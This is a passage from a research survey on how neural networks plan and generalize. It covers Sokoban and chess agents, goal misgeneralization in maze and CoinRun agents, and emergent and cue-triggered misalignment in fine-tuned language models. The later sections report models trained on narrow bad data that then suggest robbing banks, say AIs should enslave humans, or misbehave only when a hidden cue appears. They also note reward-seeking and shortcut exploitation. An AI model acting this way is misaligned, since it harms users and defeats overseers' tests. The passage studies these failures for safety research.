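*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the method. The network's memory contains 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means the agent or a box will leave that square in a certain direction, or in one of several directions. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by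 41.3%.

The network builds its plans with kernels, small tables of weights that it applies identically to every square. If the plan has a box moving right from one square, a kernel extends the plan by adding a rightward move on the next square. The kernel therefore encodes where a push takes a box, which is part of a model of how the state changes. The agent learned this even though its training did not require it to predict the next board.

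Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers. The kernels pass these numbers back along a route until they erase the route and another can replace it. When two routes compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The network tends to choose the shorter route because it connects to the target first, although the numbers do not record a route's length.

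This method is much more compact than the thousands of local rules in Othello-GPT, partly because of the network's design. Unlike Othello-GPT, the network applies each kernel at every position, so it only has to learn once how a box moves to the right.

### Planning in unfamiliar positions

The Sokoban agents can also plan on levels unlike those they trained on. Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent forming sensible plans on boards with extra boxes and targets, and on boards where walls appeared or disappeared during play. It also planned routes for boxes after they had removed the agent itself from the board.

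Generalizing to longer routes is harder. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues analysed a network trained on 10-by-10 boards. To get it to solve a 40-by-40 level, they had to make the kernels that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which kept the longer routes stable. The rule for moving a box is the same on both boards, but training had adjusted the planning process to shorter routes.

The researchers found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, so the method does not depend on a single training run. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with another architecture and in an agent trained on a simplified version of Pac-Man. But each agent learned to plan in its own game, and these studies do not show that a plan-building method learned in one game transfers to another. Bush and colleagues leave open whether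 a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The chess network Leela can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final layer did not. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used still showed look-ahead in these puzzles, although the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

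The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that late layers favour safe moves, which works well in ordinary games. They tested this by editing layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

The edit supports this explanation but doesn't prove that the edit only recovered an answer the network had already found. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The edit may therefore also make the network more aggressive in general, which helps because many puzzles reward sacrifices.

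The training objective would have favored the winning moves. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on the 8,648 puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits. These positions probably never came up in training, so nothing corrected the network's preference for safe moves there. Both its look-ahead and its preference for safe moves generalized to these unfamiliar positions, where the preference was wrong.

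## Which goal a reward-trained agent has learned

An agent can keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Only the coin had earned a reward in training, but an agent that aimed for the right-hand end would have earned just as much.

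### Many goals fit the same training

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a small example with an assistant that books flights. The assistant sees which flights a user called Alice picks, then searches for weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain her choices. Alice dislikes all three, stops most of all. Here is one of her choices, scored by her real preferences and by weights that the assistant could learn:

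| Flight | Alice: −cost − 5 × stops − 3 if at night | Assistant: cost − 5 × stops + 2 if at night |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first. But when every available flight is non-stop, the assistant picks an expensive night flight, the kind Alice likes least. A single choice by Alice between a cheap and an expensive non-stop flight, both during the day, would have ruled out the assistant's weights.

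### Wrong goals, incompetence and wrong rewards

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Let R be the intended reward and R′ a different one. In training, the best policies for R and R′ hardly differ, so the agent acts much like both. In the new situations, these policies differ, and the agent acts like the best policy for R′.

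| Failure | Was the training reward right? | Is the agent competent in the new situation? | Its score on the training reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Yes | No | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Badly specified reward | No | Yes | High |

One agent described by Shah and colleagues showed the first two failures. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the guide skilfully and repeatedly incurred penalties, although it could observe them.

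The definition in Shah and colleagues also covers systems trained without rewards. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each example the model asked for their values before answering. Given 6 + 2, Gopher first asked what 6 was, even though it could do the sum. The rule "ask at least one question, then answer" fitted all ten examples as well as the intended task did.

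When an agent misbehaves, it can be hard to tell whether it learned the wrong goal or was trained on the wrong reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human ratings, which gave advice on shoplifting. The forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the reward was right and the goal misgeneralized; if not, the reward was wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can occur in the same system.

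To distinguish wrong goals from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is following a fixed table of reactions to what is in front of it. On simulated paths in a grid, the method assigned a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking to an agent that walked to the wrong square, and about 7% to one that mostly wandered. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition still leaves "low reward" undefined, which matters for agents that reach the intended goal in some new situations but not in others.

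### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on four tasks, each with 100,000 computer-generated levels:

| Task | In training | At test | What the agent did at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
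| Maze with a coloured object | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The share of coins collected in CoinRun is weak evidence of the agent's goal, because an agent that simply heads right will often reach the coin anyway. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

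Making the coin invisible is a better control because it leaves the agent's other skills unchanged. Shah and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. In the original study, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random location in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues found that placing it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

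In the keys-and-chests task, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. With k keys and c chests, it can open at most the smaller of k and c. In training there were fewer keys than chests, so every extra key allowed another reward. The agent also found keys more often than it earned rewards, which may have made "collect keys" easier to learn. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

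In the maze with the yellow line, whether the agent chose correctly depends on what the designer wanted. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that going to the yellow gem is misgeneralization if the intended goal was a line, but correct if it was anything yellow.

#### Two proxies in one program

The CoinRun program had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

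Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor went straight through in all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall. The actor's behaviour fits "move right" better than "reach the wall", so even a perfect reading of the critic would have led to the wrong prediction.

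### Inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network from the same project. Its training mazes had the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region, not always in the exact corner. They tested it on 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a square they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them.

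Three distances helped to predict the outcome:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. A regression on all three correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

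About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. In 11 of the channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. Replacing these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes. Using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the channels carry other information as well. The difference was smaller when averaged over all squares, with move probabilities changing by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place.

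The researchers could often redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent then went towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well at locations far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. The network must therefore have other ways to locate the cheese.

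Another edit subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese. In many mazes the agent then behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the same difference did not make the agent go for the cheese more often. This suggests that the edit changes whether the network detects cheese at that spot rather than how strongly it favours cheese. The 11 channels are therefore good evidence that the network represents where the cheese is, but weaker evidence that it represents the cheese as its goal.

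### Three accounts of what the agent has

On one account, the network represents an objective and picks actions that lead to it. The best evidence for this is the single-activation edit, in which changing one number sent the agent to a new place and the rest of the network produced the moves to get there. Researchers have also found plans in Sokoban agents, which makes the account more plausible in general. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if an agent plans with a biased internal reward, a better model of the environment would make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

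**A proxy objective.** The agent consistently pursues something that went along with reward in training, such as the corner or the right-hand end. This explains the behaviour in CoinRun with very few assumptions, and it fits the runs through the wall. Proxies are also plausible because they can be simpler to learn than the real objective and can give more frequent feedback, as keys did. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. The *AI Goals Forecast*, from the AI 2027 forecasting project, lists both proxies and reward itself as possible goals of advanced AI.

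**Context-dependent impulses.** Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also supervised the maze study, proposed shard theory, a theory of this kind for human values. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes values as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular situations. For example, someone who has often enjoyed a friend's smile becomes more inclined to see that friend when the chance arises. The maze network's behavior supports this account because it went to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, and the distances partly predicted which.

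The accounts overlap, since an agent could represent a proxy internally. Context dependence alone is weak evidence for the third account, because anyone can divide a policy into pieces that are active in different situations. The pieces must also steer the agent towards different outcomes in a way that no single objective would.

#### What each account predicts in a new maze

A new maze might have a fork where one branch leads to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. A researcher could test two changes separately. The first adds bends to the cheese branch, which makes the walk longer without moving the cheese. The second moves the cheese to shorten its straight-line distance from the fork, but keeps the number of steps to the cheese and its distance from the corner the same.

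| Account | Original maze | Longer walk to the cheese | Cheese closer in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented objective: the cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese |
| Proxy objective: the corner | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Context-dependent impulses | Either, depending on distances | Cheese less often | Cheese more often |

The regression in Mini and colleagues gives rough numbers for the last row. The probability of reaching the cheese is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with

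x = 1.355 − 1.405A − 0.577B − 0.516C.

Here A is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, B is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and C is the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The size of the coefficients implies that each distance is measured in standard deviations from its average. In a maze with average distances, the probability is 79%. Making the walk two standard deviations longer lowers it to 55%, and bringing the cheese one standard deviation closer in a straight line raises it to 87%. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients, so the direction of each effect matters more than these figures.

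An agent with a represented objective could still give up on the cheese when the walk became too long, if it valued both the cheese and the corner and discounted each by the number of steps needed to reach it. But it would not respond to the straight-line distance from the fork, so the second change is the decisive one.

The data count against a single fixed destination for this network, but they only weakly favour impulses over an objective with two parts. The straight-line distance helped to predict behaviour even after accounting for steps, but leaving it out lowered the regression's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In 12 other networks trained with different cheese regions, its coefficient was zero in three and slightly positive in one.

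The cheese's location during training may determine which account fits. Networks trained with cheese only in the exact top-right corner, or in a two-by-two region there, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five region, so "go to the corner" describes them well.

### Newer tests of learned goals

Some researchers doubt that there is a goal inside a network to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers failed. The paper argues that one network's weights reveal little about its goal because so many different networks can realize the same goal. This concern is fair for raw weights, but the cheese channels are patterns of activations, which researchers can compare across situations and edit.

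*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model agent that had to reach a target in a grid. Nonlinear probes recovered a rough map that included the positions of the agent and the target, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training history predicts its preferences. They trained 108 agents to fetch objects in mazes. Twelve had one target, such as a red cross, and the others had a second training stage, usually with a different target. They then offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair.

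To see whether the preferences were coherent, they gave every object a score s and assumed that an agent picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, an agent should pick A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents picked more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly stable preferences among pairs they had never seen in training. But stable scores are compatible with all three accounts, because impulses triggered by colours and shapes could also produce them.

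Early goals also left traces. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training adjusts a few hidden numbers, such as the value of each colour and shape. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose an object's value is the sum of its colour's and shape's values, and training raises both equally until the target is worth 1:

| After training on | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
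| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second stage starts with red already worth 0.5, so the ring gains only half the value it would have gained alone. After it, the red cross is worth 1.25 and the red ring 1, so the agent would still prefer its old target. The real agents showed the same three effects: old values persisted, repeated features grew stronger, and those repeated features limited how much the agents learned about new ones.

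Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite with the yellow gem, and the video models trained by Kang and colleagues also followed colour over shape. Which feature has more influence seems to depend on the network and the particular objects, so predicting it requires data from similar agents.

### Training against the wrong goal

Adding situations that separate the two goals works, but they may be too rare to affect training much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level distinguishing if an agent can do well by the proxy goal and badly by the true one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and let returns run from 0 to 1. An agent that does perfectly on all other levels loses at most α on average. So if training only gets within ε of the best possible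 return, it can still produce an agent with the wrong goal when α is no larger than ε.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's actual return. An agent that always heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that searches for high-regret levels will therefore keep supplying levels that expose the wrong goal. The researchers prove that if training gets the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, its average return will be within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

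In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. The keys-and-chests task also needed about 10%, while a maze in which a dish served as the proxy needed about 1%. With regret-based training, 1% was enough in the corner maze. The strongest version of regret-based training worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%, but it was given the best possible return for each level.

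Without that information, the program has to estimate regret from the best return the agent has achieved so far. In keys and chests, this estimate was too low on levels with few chests, because the agent rarely did well there by chance. One regret-based method then did worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs a correct reward on the distinguishing levels, and the program must be able to create those levels if training contains none.

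Armstrong and colleagues used their proprietary method to generate two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level, from unlabelled images of new CoinRun levels. After a person chose between them, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%.

Studies of language models have found that both unwanted and beneficial behaviour can generalize beyond training. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models trained with a correct reward can still learn to exploit shortcuts, and that these habits transfer to new tasks. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the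 training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure.

Good behaviour on benchmarks is compatible with several motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that training could favour the behaviour of an AI that seeks reward, one with a mix of context-dependent patterns, or one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that these motives can lead to radically different outcomes once the AI is in use, and that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them. Tests in which a harmful action clearly earns a higher score would help identify a reward-seeker, if the AI believed the score was real.

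## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from a network's internals

Agents with very different goals can behave alike in every test, so some researchers try to predict behaviour from a network's internals instead. In 2025, one group studied hundreds of small networks and could often predict, from their attention patterns on familiar inputs, which of two rules each would apply to unfamiliar ones. Other researchers traced a broad change in the behaviour of large language models to a few directions in the activations.

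### From a mechanism to a forecast

The argument for such forecasts has three premises:

1. Researchers have found the mechanism that produces the network's behaviour on familiar inputs.
2. That mechanism stays in control when the inputs change.
3. No other mechanism, dormant on the familiar inputs, takes over.

If all three conditions hold, researchers can work out what the mechanism does with a new input and expect the network to do the same. The network that adds modulo 113 comes closest to meeting them, because its circles account for nearly all of its output. But it has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all without needing to predict the results.

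Finding the right mechanism can be hard because different parts of a network can learn different goals, as the actor and critic did in CoinRun.

When a network relies on a collection of heuristics, it is even harder to predict which of them will determine its output on an unfamiliar input. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of contributions from three rules is positive. On familiar inputs, rule A adds 3, rule B subtracts 1 and rule C is inactive, so the total is 2. If an unfamiliar input weakens A's contribution to 0.5, the total falls to −0.5 and the answer changes. The answer also changes if A and B work as before but the input activates C, which subtracts 4. An experimenter who deleted C and tested the network only on familiar inputs would see no effect.

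Some neurons in Othello-GPT depend on others to correct their errors, and many have no short description yet, so nobody can predict what they would do on a very unusual board. Other parts of a network can also override a compact mechanism, as when Leela's bias towards safe moves leads it to reject a winning move that an earlier layer had found.

### A test with 270 small networks

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. The counting rule accepts a string with as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The 1,000 test strings all had equal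 counts but bad nesting, so the rules disagreed on every one:

| String | Used in | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Training | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| `()))` | Training | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| `())(` | Test | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| `)(()` | Test | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The networks differed in their number of layers and attention heads, their weight decay and their random seeds. All of them correctly labelled at least 99% of new strings like those used in training, but their answers on the test strings differed. Sixty-six networks accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, roughly as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 based their answers on the first symbol alone.

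#### What the attention patterns predicted

Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave to each position when the network produced its answer. In `())(`, the number of opening minus closing parentheses runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third position breaks the nesting rule because the count falls below zero. Some heads consistently gave such positions more attention than other positions, and some gave them less. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated the two kinds of position in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

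They then predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on the test strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. Of the networks that rejected most of the test strings, 68% had such a head.

The researchers also compared several methods on networks that they had not used to fit the predictions. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing scores 0.5:

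| Basis of the prediction | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Forecasters who had examples of similarly trained networks could predict better without using the internals. The internals became useful when a network had a new combination of depth and weight decay. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, worked as well as patterns that people could interpret, so a good forecast did not require understanding the mechanism.

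In a second task, the 79 networks turned statements into questions. They could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or, correctly, the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Of the networks with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary, 76% mostly followed the correct rule on such sentences. The published figures imply that about two thirds of all the networks did, so knowing whether a network had such a head improved the forecast only modestly.

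#### What happened when the patterns were removed

Li and colleagues tested whether the attention patterns cause the behaviour by forcing every head in the parentheses networks to spread its attention evenly. Networks with heads that always favoured the rule-breaking positions then followed the nesting rule less. Networks with another kind of hierarchical head, whose preference depends on how the string ends, followed it more. An attention pattern can therefore predict that a network will follow a rule even when the pattern itself makes the network follow that rule less.

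This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified heads on familiar strings, as the forecast did, removing the patterns tended to weaken nesting for both kinds of head. A quarter of the heads whose preference depended on the string's ending consistently favoured rule-breaking positions on the test strings. Prediction and cause do conflict, but more narrowly than the reversal suggests. In the question task, removing the predictive heads' patterns made almost no difference.

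The edits also show that tests on familiar inputs can miss changes in how a network handles unfamiliar ones. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the unfamiliar test strings. Across networks, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

The first-symbol heuristic is the clearest sign of a dormant mechanism. It mislabels about half of the invalid training strings, so the 18 networks that used it on the test strings must have used something else on the training strings. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training, since many one-layer networks seemed to pass through a phase of using it, but they did not locate the circuit.

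Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for causal evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. When they predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct, features that helped cause the answers worked better on unfamiliar inputs than features that did not. The two findings are compatible because a by-product of training can reveal which kind of network someone is looking at, while predicting a particular answer may require knowing what produces it.

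Forecasts based on a network's internals have to be tested on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model whose errors could come from using profession as a stand-in for gender or from using gender directly. Both interpretations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so researchers can only decide between them by testing their different predictions on new inputs. Published forecasts sometimes fail such a test, as the inductive bias scores for Othello networks did when researchers compared them with accuracy on a new task.

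### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have no short list of rules that a large language model might follow. Much of the evidence about how these models' dispositions generalize comes from fine-tuning experiments that had surprisingly broad effects.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of prompts from a small set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. On a wider set of 48 questions, the rate was 6%. The misaligned answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and harmful advice. The researchers call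 this emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. They got a similar effect by training on number sequences that a model had produced when instructed to be evil, even though those instructions were not in the training data.

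#### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this misalignment inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced it by training the model on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

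The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Each direction is called a feature, and this list had 2.1 million. The search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and record how active each feature is.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose the most.
3. Add a multiple of each feature's direction d to the original model's activations, h ← h + αd, and keep the features that cause the most misalignment. Check that subtracting them from the misaligned models reduces it.
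4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the study's main comparison.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. During fine-tuning on bad car advice, strengthening an unpleasant character reduces the error because it makes such advice more likely. It also makes the model more likely to say other things that character would say.

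#### Why separate local rules are not enough

Training a model on insecure code can also change its answers about boredom or money, which would not happen if every disposition were a separate local rule. In GPT-4o, adding or subtracting a single direction in its activations changed conduct across many subjects, so the dispositions must share internal parts. Llama3-8B's arithmetic is somewhat closer to a set of separate rules, since deleting the neurons for one numerical pattern mostly harms problems that fit that pattern.

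Different training sets activated different mixtures of the ten features and produced different kinds of misconduct, and no single feature controlled all of it. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while adding a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was bad. But Wang and colleagues already knew what misconduct to look for, and they compared models before and after a short period of training. They acknowledge that finding an unknown problem after long and varied training would be harder.

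### A structure that exists before the bad training

If fine-tuning strengthens existing characters, the directions for those characters must exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in activations could come only from that description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised the differences with four directions out of a possible 5,120. The sets from different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means the same set and random sets would score below 0.001.

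Removing these shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model, which had not undergone this fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

The second result is more convincing. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the fall to zero may only show that the bad training no longer worked. Nadaf's results on intent are also the opposite of what Betley and colleagues would predict. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the same code with an educational purpose gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

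Other studies extend the evidence to more models and components. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models, and strengthening single features made aligned models give up to 62% misaligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a smaller model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Three attention heads were among the top five in all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five with the original model's:

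| Harmful advice | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, and the copies all started from the same model, which makes shared heads more likely. The heads clearly matter, but much of the misalignment caused by medical advice remained without them.

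Activations can also help predict the effects of later training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning. From these, they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

The explanation is disputed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should study how the training data generalize, using similarities between the model's representations, instead of attributing characters to models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. It traced most of misaligned models' apparent, almost immediate recovery after a few good examples to differences in the length of the training answers. It also found little evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), published in November,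 still describes the cause as an open question.

### Misconduct that waits for a cue

A shared character can also remain hidden until something in the prompt triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled its training on code.

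In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 good examples from ordinary conversations. The models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained a coding cue. The good examples may have taught them when to behave well without removing the bad character. Their continued misbehaviour is direct evidence against assuming that no dormant mechanism will take over. It also qualifies a hopeful result from OpenAI, where about 120 examples of secure code reduced a model's misalignment score to 0.1%.

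Inoculation prompting had a similar limitation. During training, this method adds a statement that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model does not learn the behaviour as a general habit. This prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but statements resembling the one used in training could trigger misalignment later, even when they meant the opposite.

A network's internals could still help reveal misbehaviour that a test misses. When 5% of the training data was insecure code, OpenAI's toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model's misalignment score was zero. Dubiński and colleagues found misconduct at the same percentage when they used a coding cue. The two studies used different good data, so this match is only suggestive. Measuring the feature in Dubiński and colleagues' models, with and without the cue, would show whether it reveals a hidden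 disposition or becomes active only when the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic reports a related signal in its work on *persona vectors*, where a direction for a trait such as "evil" becomes active before the model answers and predicts the character it will adopt.

### Three forecasts for more capable agents

Researchers disagree about how all this will play out in more capable agents. The main forecasts predict different patterns of failure:

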